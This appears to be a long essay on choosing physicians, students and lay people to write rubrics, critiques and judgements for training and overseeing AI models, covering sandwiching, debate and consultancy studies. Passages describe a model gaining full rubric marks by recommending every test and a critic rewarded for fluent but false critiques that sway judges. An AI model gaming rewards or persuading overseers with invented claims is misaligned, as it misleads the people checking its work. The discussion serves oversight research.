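Doyle based his approach on apprenticeship. A medieval cobbler made a shoe, watched his apprentice fail to make another, and mostly left him to work out why. In what Doyle calls "articulate apprenticeship", the master instead states some rules and supplies test cases. The apprentice tries to follow the rules, makes mistakes, and explains which rule led to each step. The master then corrects the rules and they try again. On this view, building an expert system is the same process with a computer as the apprentice, the most ignorant one possible.

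Doyle's evidence that experts could do this is a 1980 workshop where the organisers presented two "mystery" experts who had already documented their own expertise thoroughly. Each team of knowledge engineers built a working prototype within a couple of days. Doyle accepted that the two experts may have been unusually motivated but doubted that they were unusually good at explaining themselves. However, he ran no experiment, and two people who had documented their expertise in advance are not a typical sample.

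Bobrow and colleagues advise builders to get their knowledge from someone who has solved the problem often and can explain how, and they warn against relying on a theorist or an "eager and bright" beginner. This doesn't conflict with Doyle's use of an apprentice, because the apprentice doesn't have to supply any knowledge. The apprentice applies someone else's rules and reports exactly what happened, which a medical student could do well without knowing when a lumbar puncture is necessary.

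D'Agapeyeff would give less senior people a larger role. He says that nearly everyone finds it easier to criticise rules than to create them, and that a junior expert can write the first draft. He also suggests that a committed "second class" expert may be a good substitute for a better one who doesn't want to take part.

This approach seems sensible, but a specialist who corrects a draft may be better at spotting errors than omissions. D'Agapeyeff recalls an expert who mentioned "blue widgets" in passing near the end of a project, when the knowledge engineer had never heard of them. Before showing a physician the student's draft, a project team could ask the physician for the five worst mistakes an answer to this question could contain. It will then be obvious if the draft doesn't cover them.

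Seniority is also a poor guide to who can help. Shadbolt describes three rough types of expert, which may overlap. The academic has well-organised knowledge and likes to explain it, but may be remote from everyday problems. The practitioner thinks in terms of cases and makes decisions that fit the available time and money. The "samurai" simply performs the task, and is likely to respond to an interview by demonstrating it. D'Agapeyeff gives an example from coal mining, where experienced underground workers go to extreme lengths to keep dirt out of control units because opening one may mean taking an entire coal-cutting machine out of the mine. An expert at head office might not appreciate this. So a professor who teaches may be the best person to organise a medical rubric, but a doctor who sees patients every day should check that its advice works in practice.

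### Rubrics as rewards

In HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for judging answers in particular medical conversations and attached positive or negative points to them. An AI model then checks which criteria an answer meets. Developers can use the same kind of score in *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to produce the sorts of answers that earn high scores. If *w* is the number of points for a criterion, and *m* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, a simple version of the reward is

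$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

The top line adds up the points the answer earned, and the bottom line is the most it could have earned.

Suppose a physician's rubric for the seizure question gives 5 points for recommending a brain scan, 3 for recording the brain's electrical activity, and 2 for waiting for the results before starting medication. The student's rubric is the same but also gives 2 points for a lumbar puncture.

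| Answer | Physician's rubric | Student's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A: scan, recording, wait for results | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| B: recording, drug today, no scan | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A plus an unnecessary lumbar puncture | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both rubrics score A above B, so testing them only on the original pair would not reveal the student's mistake. In training, the student's rubric would push the model towards an unnecessary and unpleasant procedure.

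The physician's rubric has a problem too. It doesn't reward the lumbar puncture, but it doesn't penalize it either, so a model could get full marks by recommending every test in the hospital. The physician needs to add a negative criterion, such as minus 4 points for a lumbar puncture without any sign of infection, which would lower the third answer's score to 0.60.

Experts may find such criteria especially hard to supply. D'Agapeyeff noticed that people are extraordinarily good at checking their work but seldom mention the rules they use. They have to be prompted for these rules when a result looks unreasonable. For a rubric, that could mean showing the physician answers that score highly but contain too much, and asking what is wrong with them.

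The soybean and lecturer experiments also suggest a compromise between rules and labels, in which experts write the criteria and the project estimates the points from their choices. The Bradley-Terry formula can do this if an answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets. Suppose physicians compare pairs that differ only in whether they recommend the recording, and choose the answer with the recording 73% of the time. The recording is then worth 1 point on the formula's scale. If they choose the answer with the scan 95% of the time, the scan is worth about 3. The physician who wrote the rubric gave them 3 and 5 points, which makes the scan less than twice as important as the recording.

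Estimated points will also reflect the labellers' biases. If physicians prefer longer answers, and answers that mention a scan tend to be longer, mentioning a scan will earn some points that are really due to length. The project can reduce this by including length in the calculation and then leaving it out of the reward. Specialists should directly set the points for rare but dangerous faults, such as an invented drug dose, because these may appear in too few pairs for the project to estimate their importance from the labels.

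### Testing a rubric

A project can test its rubric in much the same way as Ben-David and Mandel tested the students' rules. A physician could label 100 pairs of answers, write a rubric, and then label 50 new pairs without looking at it. Someone else would score the new pairs with the rubric. The project could then see how often the rubric picks the same answer as its author. (The numbers are illustrative.)

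The rubric shouldn't have to match every label. If the physician gives their usual answer 90% of the time, even a perfect description of their judgement will match only 90% of their labels.

The same test would show who should write the rubric. One group of specialists could start from a blank page, another could answer the fixed questions, and a third could correct students' drafts. The students' uncorrected drafts would serve as a comparison. The project should test all the rubrics on the same new pairs, including some with known answers, because a rubric that perfectly matches its author's judgments will also reproduce the author's mistakes. The old experiments can't settle this question because they didn't compare the pathologists with students or the business students with specialists. The project should also record the hours each group spends, including the time specialists spend correcting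 drafts.

Whoever applies the rubric should apply it literally. Doyle warned that human readers can be too charitable to a set of rules, using common sense to fill gaps without noticing. He saw the computer's lack of common sense as an advantage because it exposed every gap. Today's AI judges may have lost that advantage. Given the criterion "recommends appropriate tests", a capable model will probably apply its own standard for which tests are appropriate, and the rubric will seem to work better than it does. A different model might apply another standard. One check is to have a student and two different models score the same answers and cite the words in the rubric that justify each point. Where they disagree, the criterion probably needs to be more specific.

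A second specialist should try the rubric early. The builders of the Dipmeter Advisor, a program that interpreted measurements from oil wells, discovered late in the project that the expert their first rules were based on worked very differently from many others in the field.

Finally, someone needs to maintain the rubric once training begins. R1's team sorted reported problems into incorrect knowledge, missing knowledge, errors in the description of a part, errors in the order, and misunderstandings by the person who complained. They made a specific person responsible for each of the first four. A similar approach would help here, because a surprising score can come from a bad criterion, a missing one, a judge model that misread the answer, or a physician who has changed their mind.

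## Collecting critiques that find and explain errors

A critique has to find the fault in a particular answer and explain it well enough for someone else to act on it, whereas a rubric lists possible faults in advance. People who can find faults can't always explain them, and vice versa. The medical student explained both complaints about the seizure answers clearly, but only the one about the missing scan was correct. A senior physician might notice the missing scan too but write only "no imaging", which another doctor would understand at once and a labeller without medical training might not.

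### How often people catch known errors

To measure how well people find errors, researchers need answers whose errors are already known. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long answers, with experts' judgements of what is wrong in the flawed ones. The medical dataset uses exam questions that were hard for a version of GPT-4, and clinicians evaluated the model's answers. They could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, far longer than most labelling projects would pay for.

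A single clinician caught 44% of the 160 flawed answers and wrongly rejected 8% of the 62 sound ones. So the clinicians were usually right when they objected, but they missed more than half of the flawed answers. These figures may overstate how well clinicians do, because Recchia and colleagues had set aside 97 questions on which neither of two clinicians agreed with the exam's official answer.

The value of an objection also depends on how common errors are. In this dataset, about 93% of the clinicians' objections were to flawed answers, because most of the answers were flawed. If only one answer in ten were flawed and the clinicians performed equally well, about 38% of their objections would be justified. A project that reviews mostly good answers should expect many false alarms, even from careful reviewers.

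More senior doctors did not clearly do better. Nine doctors shared the work of giving a second opinion, and each chose the official answer between 51% and 59% of the time. Most were general practitioners. A surgical resident and a doctor who had not yet finished the licensing process tied for second at 57%. However, they answered only 35 questions each, so the margin of error is about 16 points either way. The group also did not include top specialists for each question.

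Expectations may also matter. Before the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. The clinician who had judged every question then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answer more often (58%, up from 46%). The warning was easy to give, but it barely changed the judgments of the doctors who gave second opinions.

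Programmers did much better, identifying 98% of the faulty programs and wrongly rejecting only 1% of the working ones. The instructions asked them to supply a test that a faulty program would fail, so they could check their own verdicts, which few clinicians can do.

They did less well when they had to explain what was wrong with a written argument about a program. They correctly judged whether the argument was sound 92% of the time, but for flawed arguments their explanation matched the reference explanation only 60% of the time. When an argument reached the right conclusion through bad reasoning, the match rate fell to 26%. These are harsh measures, because two people can name different real flaws in the same argument, and an AI model decided whether the explanations matched. Even so, anyone who pays for critiques but checks only the verdicts could get many bad explanations.

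### Chess players and their own plans

People tend to look for evidence that supports an idea and neglect evidence that would refute it. *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing* (Cowley and Byrne, 2004) examined whether stronger chess players are better at refuting their own plans. It compared five masters with five weaker tournament players, whom it called "experienced novices" but who were probably closer to intermediates.

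Each player thought aloud for three minutes about each of three positions. Afterwards, the player said whether each sequence of moves would turn out well, badly or neither. Cowley and Byrne then checked these judgements with a strong chess program.

| Average number per player | Masters | Weaker players |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that matched the program's | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Correct refutations (included in the row above) | 3.2 | 1.2 |
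| Judgements that were too optimistic | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Judgements that were too pessimistic | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The masters found more than twice as many genuine refutations as the weaker players, and only slightly more of their judgements were false alarms (15% compared with 14%). The weaker players' main error was optimism. They were too optimistic in 58% of their judgements, compared with 29% for the masters. This is worrying in a critic, because someone who is too optimistic about an answer will miss its faults.

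The masters may have looked harder for refutations, or they may just have been better at recognising a bad position when they reached one. The results fit either explanation. The masters also considered more moves. With only ten players, the result is uncertain, and the published p-value of 0.039 comes from a one-sided test (a two-sided test would give about 0.08). The players were also criticising their own ideas. Cowley and Byrne note that the person who refutes a scientific theory is often not the person who invented it, so an intermediate might be tougher on a chatbot's answer than on their own plan.

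### Students who review essays

Intermediates look better in research on students who comment on each other's writing. In *Assessor writing performance on peer feedback*, Wu and Schunn studied 234 American high school students who reviewed one another's essays anonymously. The stronger writers were no more accurate at identifying problems than the weaker ones. Wu and Schunn think the structure of the review process gave the weaker writers enough support.

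Students' writing skill predicted how helpful their comments were, particularly when Wu and Schunn measured skill at the aspect of writing under review. For example, students who were good at using evidence gave more helpful comments about evidence. Weaker writers rarely gave incorrect advice, but their advice was less useful. Matching critics to the kinds of faults they know how to fix may therefore work better than ranking them by general ability.

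All the reviewers were high school students, so the study doesn't show what a professional editor would have added. Wu and Schunn also describe an earlier study by Gao and colleagues in which students commented mostly on easier problems and rarely mentioned the problems that most authors had. This looks like a shared error. A student who doesn't know that an essay needs a counter-argument will leave one out and won't notice when another student does the same.

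### The curse of expertise

Once someone has found a fault, they have to explain it to a reader who may know much less. Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long a beginner would take to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail. According to a summary by OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, the more expertise people had, the more they underestimated the time. Hinds called this the "curse of expertise".

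Experts may not realise that their knowledge makes it harder to judge what a novice will understand. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) reports experiments in which people predicted how uninformed people would perform. Participants valued extra information even when having it reduced their earnings. So asking a specialist whether a critique is clear enough for a novice is probably a poor check, and it would be better to ask a novice.

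Explaining something to people is different from predicting their difficulties. *Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001) tested explanation more directly by having experts and beginners teach novices to wire an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. Novices taught by beginners did better at the task and reported fewer problems with the instructions, but those taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field.

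Which result matters more depends on what the critique is for. If a labeller only has to repair the seizure answer, "add a brain scan" is enough. If the critique is meant to improve answers to other questions, it also needs to state the principle that a first seizure in an adult can come from something visible on a scan. A form could ask for one sentence on the fix and one on the principle. An AI model may not share a novice's trouble with abstract language, since it was trained on far more medical textbooks than any student has read, so the case for beginners' explanations is strongest when people will read them.

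### One expert or six peers

*Scaffolded writing and rewriting in the discipline* (Cho and Schunn, 2007) measured what writers did with critiques. Twenty-eight psychology students each wrote a draft, received comments and revised it. Some received comments from one expert with a PhD in the subject, some from six fellow students, and some from the one fellow student whose ratings had been most accurate. The writers did not know whether their reviewers were experts or students. The expert then rated both drafts of every paper on a seven-point scale, without knowing whose comments each writer had received.

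| Source of comments | Average change in quality |
|---|---|
| Six students | +0.85 |
| One student | +0.17 |
| One expert | −0.89 |

It would be odd if an expert's advice really made the papers worse. Cho and Schunn suggest that the expert may have marked the final drafts more strictly. That could explain why scores fell, but not why the groups differed, because she marked them all. The bigger problem is that the groups differed in the number of reviewers as well as their expertise. Six reviewers notice more than one, and a writer can see which complaints recur. Comparing one expert with one student would be fairer, but that difference was not statistically significant, with only about nine writers in each group.

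Cho and Schunn think experts may rely on knowledge that novices can't use. This fits the circuit experiment, but *Commenting on Writing* makes the explanation less convincing. Cho, Schunn and Charney (2006) classified the comments on papers from the same class and found that the expert's comments were longer than the students' and mostly suggested specific changes. Students generally found such suggestions helpful, as they did praise, so the expert wasn't simply being vague. Her suggestions may have been too hard for the students to carry out, but that is a guess.

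Later work is more favourable to teachers but doesn't overturn the result. Yang and Schunn (2026) report that students' feedback sometimes has larger effects than teachers' assessments, but that the benefits vary greatly between studies. They also say that those who give the feedback are among the people who gain most. That is a good reason to use peer review in a classroom, but critiques in a feedback project are meant to improve the AI model, so the project gains little if only the labellers learn.

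### Giving novices a rubric

*Almost an Expert* (Yuan, Luther and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a rubric could make up for a lack of expertise. Fifteen design students submitted screens for displaying the weather. The critics were 24 novices and 12 people with a design degree and professional experience. Some critics chose from a list of design principles supplied by the course's instructors and added their own comments, while others wrote in an empty text box. The students rated the critiques from 1 to 10 for helpfulness without knowing who had written them.

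| Critics | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.76 | 6.69 |
| Experts | 6.79 | 7.00 |

The rubric closed most of the gap between the novices and the unaided experts. The novices also cost less, since most of them came from a site where critics earned $3 for four designs, while most of the experts came from one where critics earned $30 for eight. The better-paid critics wrote about twice as many critiques per design, so each of their critiques cost a little over twice as much.

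There are good reasons to doubt that the novices had become almost expert. When a critic chose a principle, the website added its description to the critique, so the students were partly rating sentences their instructors had written. The principles also closely matched the assignment's grading criteria, which any student would find helpful. The ratings measured how helpful the critiques seemed, not whether the designs improved. Positive comments tended to earn higher ratings, even though one student admitted that praise felt good but gave them nothing to work on.

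The experts' advantage was in the reasons they gave. Yuan and colleagues found that, among critiques rated 9 or 10, about half of those from experts without the rubric gave a strong justification, compared with about 20% of those from novices with it. One expert suggested replacing "3 weeks" with actual dates so that readers would have less to work out. A novice wanted a darker grid for a "more natural and polished look", but didn't explain why it would have that effect.

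Novices may need less help judging which design is better than explaining why. Tanner and Landay found that novice designers identified the more attractive website 76.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% for experts. A rubric can help novices explain their judgments, but Krause, Garncarz and colleagues point out in *Critique style guide* that writing one takes experts, and that a rubric for one area of design may not work in another.

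### Training models to write critiques

Developers can show a critique to a labeller who is about to judge an answer, or use a large collection of critiques to train a *critic model*, which writes critiques. The simplest way to train one is to have it imitate critiques people have written.

An early example is *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which a critic model trained on labellers' data helped people from the same group evaluate answers. Recchia and colleagues report that labellers found about 50% more flaws with the model's help. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were serious. Labellers took only slightly longer with this help, and they edited 15% of the model critiques they used.

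The low editing rate could mean that the critiques were good or that people accepted them too readily. A critic trained this way will also tend to pick up the misconceptions of the people who taught it, such as the students' belief about lumbar punctures, and future labellers will read its critiques before they make their own judgments.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how OpenAI used planted errors to develop CriticGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written, so they knew at least one fault that a good critique should mention. They then ranked critiques of the altered programs and recorded whether each critique invented bugs or complained about trivial matters. Developers can use rankings like these to train a reward model for critiques, as they do for ordinary answers.

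People can only plant errors they understand, so top experts may be particularly useful here. For their science questions, Recchia and colleagues asked 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs, to produce wrong solutions that would fool a non-expert with internet access. GPT-4 wrote the first drafts, and the specialists changed 165 of the 198.

A critique can also be as short as a mark on the first wrong step in the reasoning. Recchia and colleagues describe work by Lightman and colleagues, who collected 800,000 labels on individual steps in solutions to math problems. A model trained with this kind of feedback solved 78% of the test problems, substantially more than a model trained only with feedback on final answers.

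By early 2025, AI critics were better than individual clinicians on the medical dataset. OpenAI's o3-mini caught 78% of the flawed answers and rejected none of the sound ones. It identified the same problem as the reference clinician in 66% of the flawed answers, compared with 34% for the human baseline. Newer models are much more capable, so a project should first find out which faults a critic model misses and then pay people to look for those.

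The experts kept a clear lead over the models in only one dataset, on the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They caught 87% of the flawed sentences with a false alarm rate of about 1%, and every model did much worse.

The accuracy of a model's verdicts can be a poor measure of the quality of its critiques, as it was with the programmers. On the science questions, GPT-4o correctly judged 70% of the solutions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 75%, but GPT-4o located the first error in only 41% of the flawed solutions, compared with 65% for Claude.

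### Scoring a critique

A project can score each critique by asking three questions:

1. Is the fault real?
2. Is it serious?
3. Does the critique change a reader's verdict correctly?

A specialist who doesn't know who wrote the critique should answer the first two questions. To answer the third, readers like those who will use the critiques should judge a pair of answers with a known winner, read the critique, and then judge the pair again.

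Suppose some readers prefer seizure answer B, which starts a drug at once and leaves out the scan, because prompt treatment sounds reassuring. They then read one of these invented critiques of B:

| Critique | Real? | Serious? | Corrects the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B doesn't recommend a brain scan, so it could miss a tumour or an old stroke." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "No imaging." | Yes | Yes | Only for readers with medical training |
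| "B doesn't say how long the recording will take." | Yes | No | No |
| "B starts medication before a lumbar puncture. Anti-seizure drugs can hide the signs of a brain infection in the spinal fluid, so doctors could miss a fatal disease." | No | No, because the danger is invented | Yes |

The last critique is fluent and alarming, and it passes the third test because it persuades readers to choose A, the better answer. But it fails the first test because its reason is false. Antibiotics given before a lumbar puncture can make an infection harder to detect, but anti-seizure drugs don't, and this patient has no sign of infection anyway.

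If developers reward a critic only for correcting verdicts, it will learn to write more critiques like this one. Imagine it makes the same complaint about 100 answers, and 60 of them happen to be the worse answer in their pair for unrelated reasons. Readers who would otherwise have guessed will follow the critique and be right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The critic appears to have helped, although it found no real faults and led readers to choose the worse answer in the other 40 pairs.

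It is safer to give no credit for a false claim, however persuasive. Each claim needs its own score, because one critique may identify a serious bug and also invent another. An AI judge may not be reliable enough to decide which claims are true. Claude Opus 4, for example, gave a high score to the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument.

Comparing a critique with a list of known errors isn't enough either, since the critic may have found a real fault that nobody listed. Even for the science questions, an AI model that could see both the correct and the flawed solution agreed with the specialists about the first error only 74% of the time.

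The test set also needs plenty of sound answers. In the FindTheFlaws medical dataset, a critic that called every answer flawed would have been right 72% of the time, while the clinicians were right 58%. The project should therefore report separately how many flawed answers a critic catches and how many sound ones it wrongly calls flawed.

The critique "No imaging" shows why the three scores are worth keeping separate. Given only a single low score, the manager might drop the physician who wrote the critique, even though a student could fix it by expanding it into a full sentence and having the physician check the result.

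## Choosing human judges who work with AI help

A labeller can often check a critique that points out a single fault. On harder questions, an AI model may know far more than the person judging it, who then has to weigh arguments without being able to check most of their facts. Suppose one AI argues that the seizure patient needs a brain scan before any medication, another argues for starting the drug today, and both cite studies. The senior physician may know some of those studies, while the student may have to work out which argument is coherent. A project manager needs to know whether the physician or the student is more likely to pick the right side.

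### Sandwiching

Researchers usually study this problem with *sandwiching*, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts do a task with the AI's help, and the researchers judge their answers against the experts'. If the non-experts come close to the experts, the same kind of help might also work on tasks where nobody is expert enough.

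In an early test by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could chat with a language model did better on difficult multiple-choice questions than either people or the model alone. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias*, they found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to get the answer right. Many may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't.

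That strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose, for illustration, that a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model gets 75% right whether or not the person knows them. The pair gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80% right without anyone evaluating an argument. If the model improves to 95%, the pair reaches 96%, so the person adds only one point. People may also have talked longer about the harder questions, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that talking did harm. But an experiment on judging arguments needs questions the judges can't already answer.

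### Debate and consultancy

The main experiments compare debate between two AIs to *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can usually question it. Researchers often make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared the two methods as part of five experiments with 507 human decisions in total. The judges were non-experts from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. The questions covered ten technologies, including 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. One asked whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had paid for exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unworkable. (It banned them.)

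Each person chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each had three turns of up to 100 words, while others questioned a consultant. Afterwards everyone answered again, and one group that had read a debate answered a different question on the same topic.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
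|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

In the first group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched from right to wrong. Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate, which is a bad combination in a labeller.

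Debate produced a real but modest improvement. People started below 50%, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately made the false statements plausible. The final score of 57.6% from 92 people is within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The true statements came from reliable sources, but no specialist checked them, so the experiment lacked the expert layer of a sandwiching study.

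About half the people in the first group started with a false belief about the topic in general, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate more than doubled their accuracy, from 20% to 44%, but most of them were still wrong.

### Judges with strong opinions

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm views. They recruited 68 lay judges, 34 with mainstream views on it and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued the cases using reference sources, and the judges could ask questions during three rounds. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, which took about 11 minutes each.

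| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues stress that final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges, but only 4.7 points higher for sceptics. Debate helped both groups by about seven points, so the difference comes from consultancy, which made the mainstream judges less accurate. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer in only 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. People who trust scientific authorities may also trust an AI that cites papers, but the study didn't test this.

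### When the AI is usually right

In a real project, a judge will work with an AI that is right more than half the time. In both experiments in *Confirmation bias*, the AI answered three-quarters of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Anyone who accepted every answer would score 75%, so extra help is useful only if judges score higher than that with it.

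The first experiment had 192 participants from Prolific. Each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. The people who read the arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect overall. They seemed to help on questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

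In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model was originally wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Catching contradictions takes skill, but it won't work on a model that is consistently wrong.

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, and half also received a GPT-4-written list of questions to research. For a Lojban translation, one suggestion was to look up the two words that differed between the options. The group with the lists got 73% right and the group without them 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions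 were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Later participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but they still showed this bias.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. But their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with about 5 for the people who saw the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, and the researchers did not assign them at random, but seeing the AI's answer seems to have brought the scores of good and bad judges closer together. A project that pays for better judges could waste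 much of the money if it shows them the AI's answer before they have done their own research.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several non-experts could do better together. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members did not have to meet, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

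Most of that rise came from the debate, not the voting. In a similar pool of participants, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so a simple majority added about one point. Weighting the votes by confidence added almost three more, but that is a difference of two groups out of 72. If three people are each right 61.3% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority should be right about 67% of the time. The actual results are too close to 67% to show how many mistakes the judges shared.

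Judges' confidence was at least informative after a debate, when judgements with a confidence of 75 or more were right 74% of the time. A project could accept those judgements and send the rest to someone else.

In another experiment, discussion did not improve accuracy. 127 people read debates and then talked in small online groups for 3 to 10 minutes, and their accuracy was 63.0% before talking and 62.2% after. The safety researchers in TASTE had an hour and knew the field, whereas these people had little to tell each other beyond what they had all just read.

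Results from panels of AI judges suggest that variety matters. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of copies of one model fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. The varied panels also had different invented personalities, so the difference may not be entirely due to the models. For human panels, it would be worth trying people with different training before adding more people from the same course.

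### Can specialists resist a bad argument?

None of these experiments directly compared people at different levels of skill. Carro's and Rahman's judges were lay people. Recchia and colleagues asked the freelancers about their medical, legal and language-construction experience, none of which significantly predicted their performance. But they tested for an effect of medical experience across all the questions, including those on law and Lojban, so they could easily have missed an advantage on the medical ones. Most of the judges were probably novices, so these experiments don't settle whether to choose the physician or the student.

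The argument for specialists is that they can check a claim instead of taking it on trust. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that checking mattered a great deal, although all their judges were AI models. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second could criticise it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the judge checked much less when there was a critic, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

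A specialist should be better at this kind of checking. But debate also helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A physician who already knows as much as the AI critic may give the best verdict but gain little from the debate. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a project with little specialist time could leave out the rebuttals.

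Expertise doesn't guarantee that someone will catch an AI's mistakes. The clinicians in FindTheFlaws caught 44% of flawed answers and wrongly rejected 8% of sound ones. Suppose a clinician with those rates reviews a model's answers to questions with two options, and switches to the other option after each rejection. If *m* is the model's accuracy, the pair's accuracy is

$$0.92m + 0.44(1-m)$$

The clinician raises accuracy from 75% to 80% with a weaker model, but lowers it from 90% to 87% with a stronger one. The break-even point is a model accuracy of about 85%. Above that, the clinician's false alarms lower accuracy more than the errors they catch raise it, unless a rejection leads to a further check instead of an automatic switch.

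### Are less certain judges better?

Someone who reasons step by step may follow an argument more closely than a specialist who recognises an answer at once, and may hold their first opinion less firmly. The experiments offer some support for the second point. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, judges who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one 61.5% of the time if their confidence was low, 50% if it was moderate and 33.3% if it was strong. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident people gained about four points more from debate, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

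Low confidence is less helpful when people hear only one side. With a consultant arguing one side, Rahman's least confident judges abandoned a correct answer 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the most confident. In debates, the rates were 11.8% for the least confident and 13.1% for the most confident. So a project might safely use tentative judges for debates but should be wary of using them when they hear from only one persuasive AI.

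Confidence is also a poor measure of skill. Some of the unsure judges were presumably guessing, and people give up guesses easily. The student with the misconception about lumbar punctures may be quite confident.

The ability to follow an argument is harder to assess from these data. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, approach it mathematically. Their judge doesn't evaluate a whole argument at once but asks the AI for details and checks them one at a time, accepting the claim only if enough checks succeed. In a simple version with *n* checks, suppose a false claim passes each check with a probability of at most *q*, and a true one passes with a probability of at least *r*, allowing for the judge's mistakes in both cases. Then

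$$P(\text{accept a false claim}) \le q^n, \qquad P(\text{accept a true claim}) \ge r^n$$

With five checks and *q* = 0.5, a false claim gets through at most 3% of the time. A true claim gets through at least 90% of the time if *r* is 0.98, but that minimum falls to 59% if *r* is 0.9. Judges therefore need more than patience, because small mistakes add up over a long review.

This could favour the student if the checks are small enough. A student who can't evaluate a treatment plan may still be able to check whether a cited trial included patients over fifty. But the guarantee depends on knowing how likely each check is to expose a false claim. That is possible when checking randomly chosen entries in a conference schedule for conflicts, but few medical arguments are that orderly. The theory also has not been tested with human judges.

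To compare judges directly, researchers could have specialists, advanced students and lay people judge the same questions, some after a debate and some after hearing one AI. They should report how many of the AI's errors each group catches and how many of its correct answers each group rejects. They would also need a reliable answer key, which is becoming harder to get from experts.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

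*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects research problems with unpublished answers from physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for an average of under $3 per problem.

After the final runs, the researchers found that the wording of two problems left a convention unspecified, and they had to adjust even this answer key to accept more than one answer. The problems came from leading specialists, so hiring better experts would not have been an easy fix. Some of the physicists had also used AI tools to work out their answers, which makes the key less purely human than it looks.

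Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found more serious problems on a larger scale, including wrong official answers. Faculty members and graduate researchers examined 308 apparent errors by AI models on six physics tests. They attributed 194 to the question or the official answer, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the models. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the official answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same number.

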